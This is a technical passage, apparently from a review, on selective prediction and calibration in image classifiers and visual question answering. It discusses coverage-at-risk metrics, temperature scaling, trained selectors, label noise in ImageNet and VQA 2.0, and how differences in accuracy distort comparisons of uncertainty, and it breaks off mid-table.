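Researchers usually compute C@R by choosing the threshold on the same test answers they use to measure coverage. This inflates the result, because a threshold can meet the risk limit by chance. Suppose each of a model's answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever its confidence. No threshold can bring the true risk down to 5%, so the true C@5% is zero. But on a test set of 100 answers, there is a 39% chance that at most one of the 20 most confident answers is wrong, which would make the measured C@5% at least 20%.

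Wieczorek and colleagues, who used C@R in their VQA study, call choosing the threshold on test data a weakness but defend it. If each method's threshold came from separate validation data, one method might answer more questions while another stayed closer to the permitted risk, and it would be unclear which was better. Effective reliability, a score that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, avoids this weakness by setting its threshold on validation data.

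Someone who deploys a model has no test labels and must choose the threshold in advance. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a threshold chosen on m validation examples to give coverage c misses that coverage by an amount on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m). For a coverage of 50%, that is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.3 points with 22,000. The measured risk also varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on 1,000 accepted answers if the true risk is 1%.

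Large test sets reduce the effect of chance at moderate risk levels, but not at very low ones. At a risk of 0.5%, each error must be offset by 199 correct answers. A model with a C@0.5% of 10% on 50,000 images accepts 5,000 answers, at most 25 of them wrong, so a few wrong labels among the most confident answers can change the result substantially. Wieczorek and colleagues found their results stable only down to a risk of about 0.5% and reported no lower level.

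### A study of 523 ImageNet classifiers

In the largest survey of selective prediction on ImageNet, Galil and colleagues (2023) measured how well 523 trained classifiers from the public collections torchvision and timm ranked their answers by softmax confidence. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The comparable range on CIFAR-10 was 0.92 to 0.94.

Certain vision transformers were the most useful models for abstention. One reached 99% accuracy when it answered 47% of the images, and 95% when it answered 80%. No other type of network could answer more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, never reached even 95% accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. A smaller transformer with lower overall accuracy stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%.

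This model reached 99% accuracy on nearly half the images, even though well over 1% of ImageNet's validation labels appear to be wrong. Wrong labels must be much rarer among the images it answered confidently, or it must have learned to reproduce some of them.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one aspect of training. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved both AUROC and calibration more than any other technique they examined. It often helped even when the imitated network was worse on both measures. They could not explain why some vision transformers did so well and others did not. Pretraining on a larger dataset did not explain the difference, since some of the best had no pretraining, and neither did elaborate image augmentation. The successful training recipes all used batches of 4,096 images, but the researchers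 doubted that this explained such a large gap.

Monte Carlo dropout lowered the AUROC of all 11 networks tested, by between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points. The ordinary networks used their highest softmax output as confidence, while the dropout versions used the entropy of probabilities averaged over 30 passes, so some of the loss may come from the entropy score rather than from dropout.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably rank their answers better. Across all the models, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE (rank correlation −0.44). But among 28 versions of one transformer design, XCiT, the correlation was +0.76, so the versions that ranked their answers better were usually worse calibrated. These models are now several years old, and their relative performance is weak evidence about current ones.

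### Does temperature scaling affect abstention?

Whether temperature scaling can help a model decide when to abstain depends on the output function. Dividing all logits by the same number keeps the order of the answers to a single question, which is why it is often said that scaling cannot help. But abstention depends on the order of confidence across different questions, which scaling can change under some output functions.

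With sigmoid outputs, a model's confidence depends only on its highest logit. If that logit is 3 for one question and 2 for another, dividing both by the temperature T leaves the first higher. The order of all the questions stays the same, so AUROC, AURC and C@R don't change.

With softmax outputs, confidence depends on how far every other logit lies below the highest one. Writing d_j for the gap to answer j, it is

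confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

where the sum runs over all answers except the top one. Changing T changes how much the small gaps count relative to the large ones. Two images with three possible classes show the effect:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.436 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.356 |

The model is more confident about the second image at T = 1 and about the first at T = 10, and the order switches at a temperature of about 1.3. The first image has two classes with similar logits and a third with a much lower one, while the second has one class with a logit slightly above the other two. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends almost entirely on the gap between the top two logits, which is larger for the second image. At very high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit lies above the average of all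 the logits, and this distance is larger for the first image.

With only two classes there is a single gap, so temperature scaling cannot change the order. It should therefore matter for abstention on ImageNet but not on VQA 2.0, where models usually have sigmoid outputs. The 2026 experiments in which Wieczorek and colleagues introduced CVP support this. The table gives results for the mean network before and after temperature scaling. In NLVR2, a model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, so there are two possible answers.

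| Model and benchmark | C@0.5% | C@1% | AURC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.1% → 10.2% | 23.7% → 23.5% | 6.26 → 6.28 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 39.2% → 37.4% | 52.8% → 51.9% | 2.42 → 2.46 |
| BEiT-3 base, NLVR2 | 8.5% → 8.5% | 17.1% → 17.1% | 5.61 → 5.61 |
| BEiT-3 base, VQA 2.0 | 13.8% → 13.8% | 22.1% → 22.1% | 7.67 → 7.67 |
| ViLT, VQA 2.0 | 2.4% → 2.5% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 10.53 → 10.53 |

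On NLVR2, the ECE fell from 5.92% to 1.21%, but no measure of abstention changed. ViLT's change of 0.1 points on VQA 2.0 cannot come from a true reordering of answers. It may arise because computers store confidence with limited precision, so scores very close to 1 can be tied before scaling and distinct afterwards.

On ImageNet, coverage rose from 7.1% to 10.2%, but the other two measures became slightly worse. The standard errors over five training runs were 1.0 and 0.5 points, so the gain is probably more than variation between runs. It still depends on few images, because an extra 3.1 percentage points of coverage on a test set of 50,000 is 1,550 answers, which allows only about eight more errors. On CIFAR-100, scaling reduced coverage at both risk levels.

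Galil and colleagues had reported a more favourable result, that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. They fitted a temperature to each of their 523 classifiers on 5,000 validation images and tested on the other 45,000. The models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse. A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, which several recent ImageNet models show. Underconfident networks often spread a little probability over hundreds of unlikely classes. They may benefit because a lower temperature reduces the influence of those classes on the ranking, though the study did not test this.

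Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling must have only a small effect on the ranking of images by confidence, because two images change places only at isolated temperatures where their confidences are exactly equal. This understates the effect, since scaling from T = 1 to T = 2 reverses every pair that crosses once between those values, not only those that cross exactly at T = 2. The number of such pairs has to be measured. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks but left the excess AURC nearly unchanged.

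For softmax models with many classes, temperature scaling can change which questions a model declines. The change is usually small and can go in either direction. If an app uses a fixed threshold, such as accepting every answer with confidence of at least 0.8, scaling also changes how many answers it gives, even when their ranking by confidence stays the same. C@R does not capture this effect because its threshold is set again for each evaluation.

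Other corrections can do more damage to the ranking. Histogram binning gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, so a threshold must accept or reject the whole bin. If the top bin contains 60% of the answers and 3% of them are wrong, no threshold can bring the risk down to 0.5%, even if a threshold on the original scores could. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning or vector scaling for abstention. They cite *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, which found that these methods lowered AUROC, although histogram binning gave some of the lowest ECEs.

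### What limits selective classifiers

A ResNet-50 with 77.2% accuracy that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could answer 77.6% of ImageNet's images at a risk of 0.5%. The one in the table above managed between 7% and 10%. Rabanser and Papernot study this kind of shortfall, which they define at each coverage as the difference between the accuracy of a perfect ranking and the model's accuracy on the answers it accepts. Averaged over all coverages, it is the excess AURC. They bound it by a sum of five terms:

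- Noise in the labels. Some images are ambiguous or mislabelled, and no score computed from the image can reveal which label the annotators chose.
- Limits of the model, which may be too simple to find the best answer even where the image is clear.
- Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images.
- Sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples.
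- Imperfect training, and differences between the training data and the data in use.

Ranking error is the term that a better confidence score can reduce. Suppose a model's answers to four images have chances of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 of being right, and the model may give only two of them. Its best choice is the first two, which have an expected accuracy of 0.925. If it gives the first and third instead, its expected accuracy is 0.775, so its ranking error is 0.15.

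The bound works better as a checklist than as an exact account. Its terms overlap, since a stronger network usually ranks its answers better too. The formula for the second term also seems faulty. In the paper's two-class version, it compares the chance that the model's answer is right with the chance that the label is class 1. If an image certainly belongs to class 0 and the model assigns it to class 0, the term equals 1 when it should be 0.

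The experiments broadly support the list. On CIFAR-100, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a small one, and images on which human annotators disagreed more had lower curves. Ensembles of five networks reduced the excess AURC more than temperature scaling or a training method that revises doubtful labels. Averaging networks also changes their answers, so better ranking may not be the only reason for the gain.

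Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, cite Chow's 1970 result that the highest class probability is the best possible score for abstaining if the probabilities are calibrated. The result requires each image's confidence to match the probability that the answer for that image is correct, or at least to rank the images in the same order as those probabilities. Calibration of the top answer alone is not enough, because a model can achieve it by giving every image the same confidence.

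Researchers can look for remaining ranking error by training a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out usable information. Rabanser and Papernot link this test to a stricter form of calibration, which must hold within many subgroups of images as well as overall.

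Sarkar and colleagues wanted to use the similarity score from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to decide whether to accept another model's answer. They compared images from UCF-101, a collection of human actions in 101 classes, with their correct class names, and found that the scores varied widely within some classes and much less in others. A single threshold may then reject many right answers in one class while accepting errors in another. Their remedy, which needs no further training, replaces an image's representation with an average over similar examples from a reference collection, and measures the proposed answer's similarity relative to that of alternative answers. It gave better selective prediction than the raw CLIP score in tests on classification, captioning and matching images to text.

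## Human disagreement and abstention on VQA 2.0

Ten people answered each question in VQA 2.0 and often disagreed, so an answer can be partly right. This changes what calibrated confidence means and affects the measured risk of a model that answers only some of the questions.

### From ten answers to one score

The standard score, VQA accuracy, depends on how many annotators gave the same answer as the model. If n of nine annotators did so, the answer earns

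credit = min(n / 3, 1)

The evaluation leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn and averages the results. This keeps the score comparable with human accuracy, because an annotator's answer can only be checked against the other nine.

Suppose two of the ten wrote "tan". In two of the ten rounds, one of them is left out, so n is 1 and the credit is 1/3. In the other eight rounds, n is 2 and the credit is 2/3. The average is 0.6.

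| Annotators who gave the answer | Average over the ten rounds | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | always 1 | 1 |

An answer can therefore earn full credit even if six of the ten people wrote something else. If five people call a wall "white", four "tan" and one "off-white", both "white" and "tan" score 1, and "off-white" scores 0.3. On some questions no answer scores 1, such as when all ten people wrote different answers and the best possible score is 0.3.

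Partial credit also limits what perfect abstention could achieve. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model in the study by Whitehead and colleagues, has an accuracy of 70.0%. If every answer were either right or wrong, a perfect ranking would let it answer 70.7% of the questions at a risk of 1%. The actual limit is 65.7%, because some of its accuracy comes from answers that receive only partial credit. About 78% of its answers match at least one annotator's answer, and these receive an average credit of 0.90.

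### Calibration against partial credit

When correctness is fractional, a model is calibrated if its confidence equals the expected credit, so answers with confidence 0.6 should earn 0.6 on average. To compute the ECE, Wieczorek and colleagues replace the share of right answers in each bin with the average credit.

A calibrated confidence then tells a user less than it does on a task with one right answer. Suppose two models each give 100 answers with confidence 0.6. Every answer from model A matches two of the ten annotators and earns 0.6. Model B gives 60 answers that earn full credit and 40 that match no annotator. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but model B's 40 unmatched answers make it much more dangerous for someone who cannot see the picture.

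A model's confidence can match people's votes and still be poorly calibrated against the correct labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* tests this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that each have an original label and three more labels from different people. The researchers fitted CLIP's probability that an image shows an animal rather than a vehicle to the average vote. This reduced the calibration error measured against the votes but increased the error measured against the original labels. Presumably, annotators' occasional mistakes pulled the average votes towards 50%, so the fitted probabilities became too cautious. VQA 2.0 has no separate reference labels, so the same check would require new judgements.

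Whitehead and colleagues compute the ECE differently, counting only the most common human answer as right. For the wall above, "white" would be right and "tan" wrong, although both earn full credit. By this method, their four models have ECEs of 0.15 to 0.20, which are not comparable with ECEs based on partial credit.

### ImageNet's hidden alternatives

ImageNet has the same kind of ambiguity, but its labels don't show it because each image has only one. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglasses" and "sunglass". When they ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images labelled "laptop", it classified 36% as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook".

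If half the images of a certain kind of portable computer are labelled "laptop" and half "notebook", a model that gives each class a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated against ImageNet's labels. But if either name counts as correct, the model's answer is always right, so its confidence of 0.5 is far too low.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) published the first widely used relabelling of the whole ImageNet validation set. They gathered candidate labels from six models and added the original label, which gave about seven candidates per image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each candidate was present. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers left out the remaining 3,163 images because they had no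 accepted label. The new measure, ReaL accuracy, counts a prediction as right if it matches any accepted label.

A ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones. If its average confidence were 80% on both sets of images, it would look overconfident by 3.9 points on the original labels and underconfident by 2.9 points on the new ones. But part of the rise in accuracy comes from excluding 3,163 images. If the network had matched none of their original labels, removing them would alone have raised its accuracy by 5.1 points.

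The newer relabelling by Volkov and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because they report both accuracies on the same 48,114 images, after excluding images that show no ImageNet class.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.4 is a general language model that accepts images, and SigLIP2 matches images to text. The other two models learned from ImageNet's own labels, and their accuracy hardly changes. Wrong labels therefore hide little underconfidence in a model like EVA-02, but may hide several points in a model that never learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels.

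These habits are visible in the results. On 2,763 images that show a single class, but not the one in the original label, EVA-02 names the correct class 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%, although EVA-02 is much more accurate overall. Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect in images with several valid labels. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time. Two of the better models matched it 71% of the time, evidently because they had learned which of the objects ImageNet tends to name.

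This causes trouble for corrections that treat label errors as random. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a share ε of the labels has been replaced by a random choice among the other K − 1 classes. A model with true accuracy A then matches the recorded label with probability

(1 − ε) · A + ε · (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving this for A gives a corrected accuracy, which can replace the measured accuracy in each bin when computing the calibration error. About 8.6% of the original labels are wrong on the 48,114 images above, and EVA-02 matches 91.3% of the original labels. With the formula, its estimated true accuracy would be almost 100%, but its accuracy on the new labels is 91.4%. The correction may suit datasets with random clerical errors, but on ImageNet a good model's wrong answer is often the same as the wrong label.

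Studies that relabelled ImageNet disagree about the right labels. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier studies and found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one of them. Only 33% of the whole validation set had identical labels in every study that reviewed them. Estimates of how many images deserve several labels run from 11% to 33%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to annotators who at first labelled every object they could find. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which leaves out most wildlife classes, puts the share at about 40%. Measured calibration on ImageNet therefore depends on which set of labels is used, just as on VQA 2.0 it depends on how partial credit is treated.

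### Bringing abstention to VQA

Whitehead and colleagues were the first to study abstention systematically in VQA. They tested four models, Pythia, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and CLIP-ViL. All four had more than 70% accuracy on the official test-standard questions, but they scored between 64.6% and 70.0% on the study's own test questions.

The researchers trained the models on the usual training set and used the three-way split of the validation questions described earlier, with 86,000 questions for training selectors. No photograph appears in more than one part of the split. They compared three ways of scoring an answer:

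- The highest softmax probability, which needs no extra training.
- The highest probability after vector scaling.
- A trained selector, a small network that predicts how much credit the answer will earn. It receives the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. The VQA model's own weights stay fixed.

They left out temperature scaling, which they assumed had no effect on how questions rank by confidence.

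The table shows the coverage at a risk of 1%, with the limit set by perfect abstention in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Highest probability | Vector scaling | Trained selector | Perfect abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.84% | 6.22% | 8.30% | 60.3% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.49% | 8.81% | 11.26% | 63.0% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.85% | 9.72% | 10.67% | 64.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.83% | 12.43% | 15.66% | 65.7% |

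When the models used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain, they could each answer less than 7.5% of the questions at this risk. The trained selector raised CLIP-ViL's coverage from 6.8% to 15.7% without changing any of its answers. That was still about 50 percentage points below what perfect abstention would allow.

The selector helps most when errors must be rare. It raised CLIP-ViL's coverage from 34.1% to 37.9% at 5% risk, but only from 82.3% to 82.7% at 20% risk. At 20% risk, the model can answer most questions anyway, so ranking them matters less.

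In further tests on the 22,000 questions set aside for validating selectors, the selector could answer 12.9% of the questions at 1% risk when it had all its inputs, 0.02% when it had only the question, and none when it had only the image. A version trained only to classify answers as right or wrong, instead of predicting partial credit, reached 6.5%. The version that predicts credit can learn to rank an answer worth 1 above one worth 0.3.

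Whitehead and colleagues also tried using the 86,000 questions to train CLIP-ViL itself instead of the selector. This raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 70.5% and its coverage at 1% risk from 3.3% to 6.6%, far less than the 12.9% achieved with the selector. At 20% risk, the extra accuracy helped more than the selector, giving 83.3% coverage compared with 82.3%.

The researchers chose thresholds on validation questions, and VisualBERT's risk on the test questions differed from the target by at most 0.26 percentage points. They call this reasonable generalisation, but at a target of 1% the trained selector overshot by 0.22 points, about a fifth more risk than the user had accepted.

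### Effective reliability

It is often easier to say how bad a wrong answer would be than to choose an acceptable error rate. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed effective reliability, written Φ_c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. Each question contributes

- the credit, if the model answers and earns any;
- −c, if it answers and earns nothing;
- 0, if it abstains.

The score is the average over all questions. A model that always abstains scores 0. A model gets its maximum score, which equals its ordinary VQA accuracy, if it abstains on exactly the questions where its answer would have a VQA accuracy of 0.

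If answers are simply right or wrong, the best rule for abstaining follows directly. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected contribution of p − (1 − p)c. This is positive when p(1 + c) > c, so the model should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.909 for a penalty of 10 and 0.990 for a penalty of 100. At a penalty of 100, one error cancels the gain from 100 right answers.

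With partial credit, the model should instead answer if the expected credit exceeds c times the chance of earning nothing. Confidence alone is no longer enough to decide this, even if it is perfectly calibrated. At a penalty of 10, the two models with confidence 0.6 would both abstain under the formula. But model A never earns zero, so it gains 0.6 on every question it answers, while model B loses 3.4 on average.

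Whitehead and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing whichever threshold gives the highest Φ_c on the validation questions. CLIP-ViL's scores on the test questions, in percent, were:

| Penalty | Answering everything | Highest probability | Vector scaling | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| 10 | −153.3 | 21.9 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

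A model that abstained perfectly would score 70.0 in every row. At a penalty of 100, the best method here scores much closer to a model that never answers than to 70.0.

The threshold applies to the least certain answer that the model accepts, so the average risk should be well below 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. With the trained selector, CLIP-ViL's risk was 18.2% at a penalty of 1 (limit 50%), 5.4% at 10 (limit 9.1%) and 0.6% at 100 (limit 0.99%). Its coverage fell from 79% to 40% and then to 11% as the penalty rose.

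### Learning from models that have not seen the question

A trained selector needs examples of the VQA model's mistakes, but the model makes too few of them on the questions it was trained on. CLIP-ViL scores 87.4% on its training questions and about 71% on new ones. A selector that learns from the training questions will overestimate how often the model is right and accept too many answers. Whitehead and colleagues therefore held back 86,000 questions, which left less data for training both the model and the selector.

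Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) found a way to use every question for both purposes, which they describe in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*:

1. Divide the training questions into ten parts that share no photographs.
2. Train ten copies of the VQA model, each on nine of the parts.
3. Let each copy answer the part it has not seen, and record the credit its answers earn.
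4. Train the final VQA model on all ten parts.
5. Freeze the final model and train a selector on top of it to predict the recorded credits.

If a copy of the model fails on an unseen question, similar questions are probably hard for the final model too, even if it has memorised the answer to that one. Training the ten copies takes much more compute, but only the final model and its selector are needed afterwards.

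Dancette and colleagues tested the method on CLIP-ViL and on OFA, a newer model that generates answers piece by piece but only from a fixed list. The method was partly meant for questions unlike the training data, but it also helped on VQA 2.0 alone. The table gives coverage at a risk of 1%. In the held-out column, the VQA model was trained on the original training set and the selector on the 86,000 extra questions. In the other columns, the VQA model was trained on both sets.

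| Model | Highest probability | Selector, held-out questions | Selector, same questions as the model | Selector, learning from peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 5.5% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| OFA-Base | 14.9% | 23.8% | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| OFA-Large | 16.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 32.9% |

The last two columns are the fairest test of the method because they compare results for the same VQA model with the same answers. Learning from peers nearly tripled CLIP-ViL's coverage but added only 1.1 to 1.4 points to that of the OFA models. Dancette and colleagues suggest that the OFA models had memorised less. OFA-Base scored 82.9% on its training questions and 75.2% on the test questions, a gap less than half as large as CLIP-ViL's.

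The paper's main result is that it doubled the previous best coverage, from 15.8% to 32.9%. Most of that gain comes from replacing CLIP-ViL with OFA-Large, which reaches 30.9% with the older method of training a selector. Wieczorek and colleagues later improved coverage at low risk levels by changing how the VQA model itself is trained, without a separate selector.

The method seems to work almost as well with two copies of OFA-Base as with ten, with coverage at 1% risk of 27.6% instead of 27.7%. Training the selector on a tenth of the questions reduced coverage more, to 23.3%.

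Coverage at 1% risk is also unstable when it relies on a model's own probabilities. OFA-Base reached 3.5% when trained on the original training set and 14.9% when trained with the extra questions, although its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Both figures use the best threshold for the test questions. With a threshold fixed on validation data, the version trained with the extra questions answered only 4.3% of the questions, at a risk of 0.8%. OFA-Large with the peer-trained selector was much steadier, answering 32.8% at a risk of 0.99%, almost the same as with the best threshold.

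### How much of the remaining error is annotation noise?

Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand whether the errors that remain at low risk are real. For every combination of model and scoring method, they examined all the answers that were accepted at the threshold tuned for a penalty of 100 but earned no credit. Some of these were acceptable because the annotators had missed a valid answer, or because the model had used a synonym, given part of the right answer, or written a singular for a plural.

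About 93% of the answers marked wrong were really wrong. The share ranged from 85% to 100% and was lowest for the trained selectors, at 85% to 88%. We would expect a better selector to lower this share, because it removes more of the real mistakes but should still keep good answers that the annotators missed.

Correcting the marks did not change the ranking of the three scoring methods for any model. In the run that the researchers checked, CLIP-ViL's score with the trained selector rose from 8.74 to 9.31. With this penalty and 106,000 test questions, each wrong answer lowers the score by almost 0.1 points, so the whole increase comes from about six answers.

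The check did not cover partial credit, which also adds to risk. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which ten match three annotators and earn 90% credit, and the rest earn full credit. Its risk is already 1%, even though several annotators gave each answer.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the risk comes from answers with partial credit. At a penalty of 100, CLIP-ViL with the trained selector answers 11.37% of the questions at a risk of 0.60%. These answers therefore receive 11.30 points of credit, but the model's effective reliability is 8.00. The 3.30-point difference must be penalties, so answers with no credit make up 0.033% of all questions, or 0.29% of those it answered. That is about half of the 0.60% risk, and the rest comes from answers with partial credit. The same calculation gives about half for the other three models.

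If about an eighth of the answers with no credit are acceptable, as the manual check suggests, then clear mistakes that match no annotator account for a little over 40% of the measured risk. Some of the remaining risk may also come from clear mistakes, since an answer that matches one careless annotator earns 0.3 even if it is plainly wrong. Nobody has checked how often this happens. But a selector that rejected every clear mistake would still show some risk on VQA 2.0, and it could reduce that risk further only by abstaining on questions where people disagree.

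Guo matched 5,646 images from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images on which classifiers fail, to the ImageNet validation set. Beyer and colleagues' raters had accepted none of the proposed labels for 39% of these images, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (2024) likewise finds almost no label errors where a model's overconfidence is near zero, and more label errors as overconfidence rises. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review of model errors on images with several valid labels, in which nearly half of the supposed errors were acceptable alternatives. A confident error on ImageNet is therefore weaker evidence against a model than an ordinary error, and only confident errors remain at very low risk levels.

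## How a difference in accuracy distorts a comparison of uncertainty

Some methods, such as deep ensembles and variational learning, change a model's answers as well as its confidence, so a fair comparison has to separate the two effects. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but all have drawbacks.

### The argument step by step

The case against comparing such methods directly rests on three premises:

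1. Methods that change a model's answers usually change its accuracy too.
2. The common measures of uncertainty depend on how many answers are right, as well as on the confidence attached to them.
3. In common situations, such as overconfidence, more right answers improve these measures even if the confidence scores stay the same.

It follows that a better value on such a measure does not by itself show that a method estimates uncertainty better.

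The ECE is the simplest example. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a. All its answers fall into one bin, so

ECE = |a − q|

If a model's confidence is always 0.9, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% halves the ECE, from 0.20 to 0.10, although its confidence scores do not change. Raising accuracy has the opposite effect on an underconfident model. If the confidence is always 0.75, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% doubles the ECE, from 0.05 to 0.10.

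Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the argument to models whose confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with average μ₁, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with average μ₀. They differ only in accuracy. If both are overconfident in every bin, the ECE is the average confidence minus the accuracy, or

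ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

If a model's confidence averages 0.95 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 70% to 80% lowers its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.205 to 0.12.

The ECE is still correct, because a confidence of 0.9 is closer to the truth if 80% of the answers are right than if 70% are. But a lower ECE does not mean that the method has become better at identifying which answers are likely to be wrong.

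Recalibration removes the effect of accuracy from the ECE but not from proper scores. Suppose one model is 70% accurate and another is 80% accurate, and each assigns every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy. Both have an ECE of zero. The average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which is a proper score, is a(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a, so it is 0.21 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. The more accurate model scores better, although neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

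Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by comparing eight pairs of models or settings on five sets of questions. The more accurate one model was than the other, the greater its advantage in ECE tended to be. The correlation between the two differences was −0.67, which is negative because a lower ECE is better. This result is expected if the argument is right, but it doesn't prove that accuracy was the cause, since more capable models may also have better confidence estimates.

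### Measures of ranking

Measures for selective prediction have a similar problem. The earlier AURC example had five answers which, from most to least confident, were right, right, wrong, right and wrong. A second model gives the same answers except that its fifth is right, so its only error is the third answer.

| | Errors in places 3 and 5 | Error in place 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
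| AURC (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.157 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| C@25% | 80% | 100% |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second model has better AURC, AUGRC and coverage, but the first has better AUROC and excess AURC. The second model's AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, because its one error ranks above two right answers and below the other two.

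The second model is still the better one to use, because its risk is the same or lower at every level of coverage. Its AUROC is lower because it corrects the error on which the first model had its lowest confidence. The only remaining error is harder to detect from confidence. A method that fixes a model's easily detected mistakes can therefore improve the model and lower its AUROC.

Ashukha and colleagues conclude that AUROC for detecting a model's errors is not comparable between models. Detecting errors means classifying each answer as right or wrong. If two models make different errors, their AUROCs are measured on different classification tasks, and one task may be harder than the other. The objection doesn't apply to detecting images from outside the training data, because the same images count as foreign for every model.

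The objection is strongest when the models' errors differ greatly. If a method leaves every answer unchanged, as temperature scaling does, the task is the same before and after, and the two AUROCs are directly comparable. If two networks disagree on 2% of images, the tasks are almost the same, but that 2% could still account for a small difference in AUROC.

Ashukha and colleagues instead recommend the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of answers rejected. The area under this curve is 1 minus the AURC when both are averaged over the same points. It therefore puts the models on a common scale but includes the full effect of accuracy.

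### ImageNet models in 2021

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, even as their error rates fell. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) encountered the problem with the ECE when they tested whether this still held for ImageNet classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured accuracy and ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 equal-mass bins.

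Three recent families, vision transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer (which consists only of fully connected layers) and BiT (a family of large ResNets), were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks such as AlexNet. The results therefore did not support a general decline in calibration. Within most families, however, the larger networks were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling.

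Accuracy and calibration can also change independently. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data raised accuracy, but the ECE of the smallest network after temperature scaling barely changed, at 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Higher accuracy therefore may not lower the ECE, especially once temperature scaling has corrected the average level of confidence.

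These models are now old, and several newer ones are underconfident, as the section on calibration described. The study's most lasting result concerns the ECE itself, whose sampling error depends on accuracy. For a bin with n answers, Minderer and colleagues show that the measured squared gap between accuracy and confidence exceeds the true one on average by

[α(1 − α)(1 − 2δ) + v] / n

Here α is the bin's true accuracy, v is the variance of confidence within the bin, and δ is the difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers. In a narrow bin, v and δ are close to zero, which leaves α(1 − α)/n. This is 0.25/n at 50% accuracy and 0.09/n at 90%, so the excess is larger for the less accurate model.

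A change in the number of bins can then reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each give nearly the same confidence to all 40,000 images. The table shows the root-mean-square gap that one would expect to measure:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
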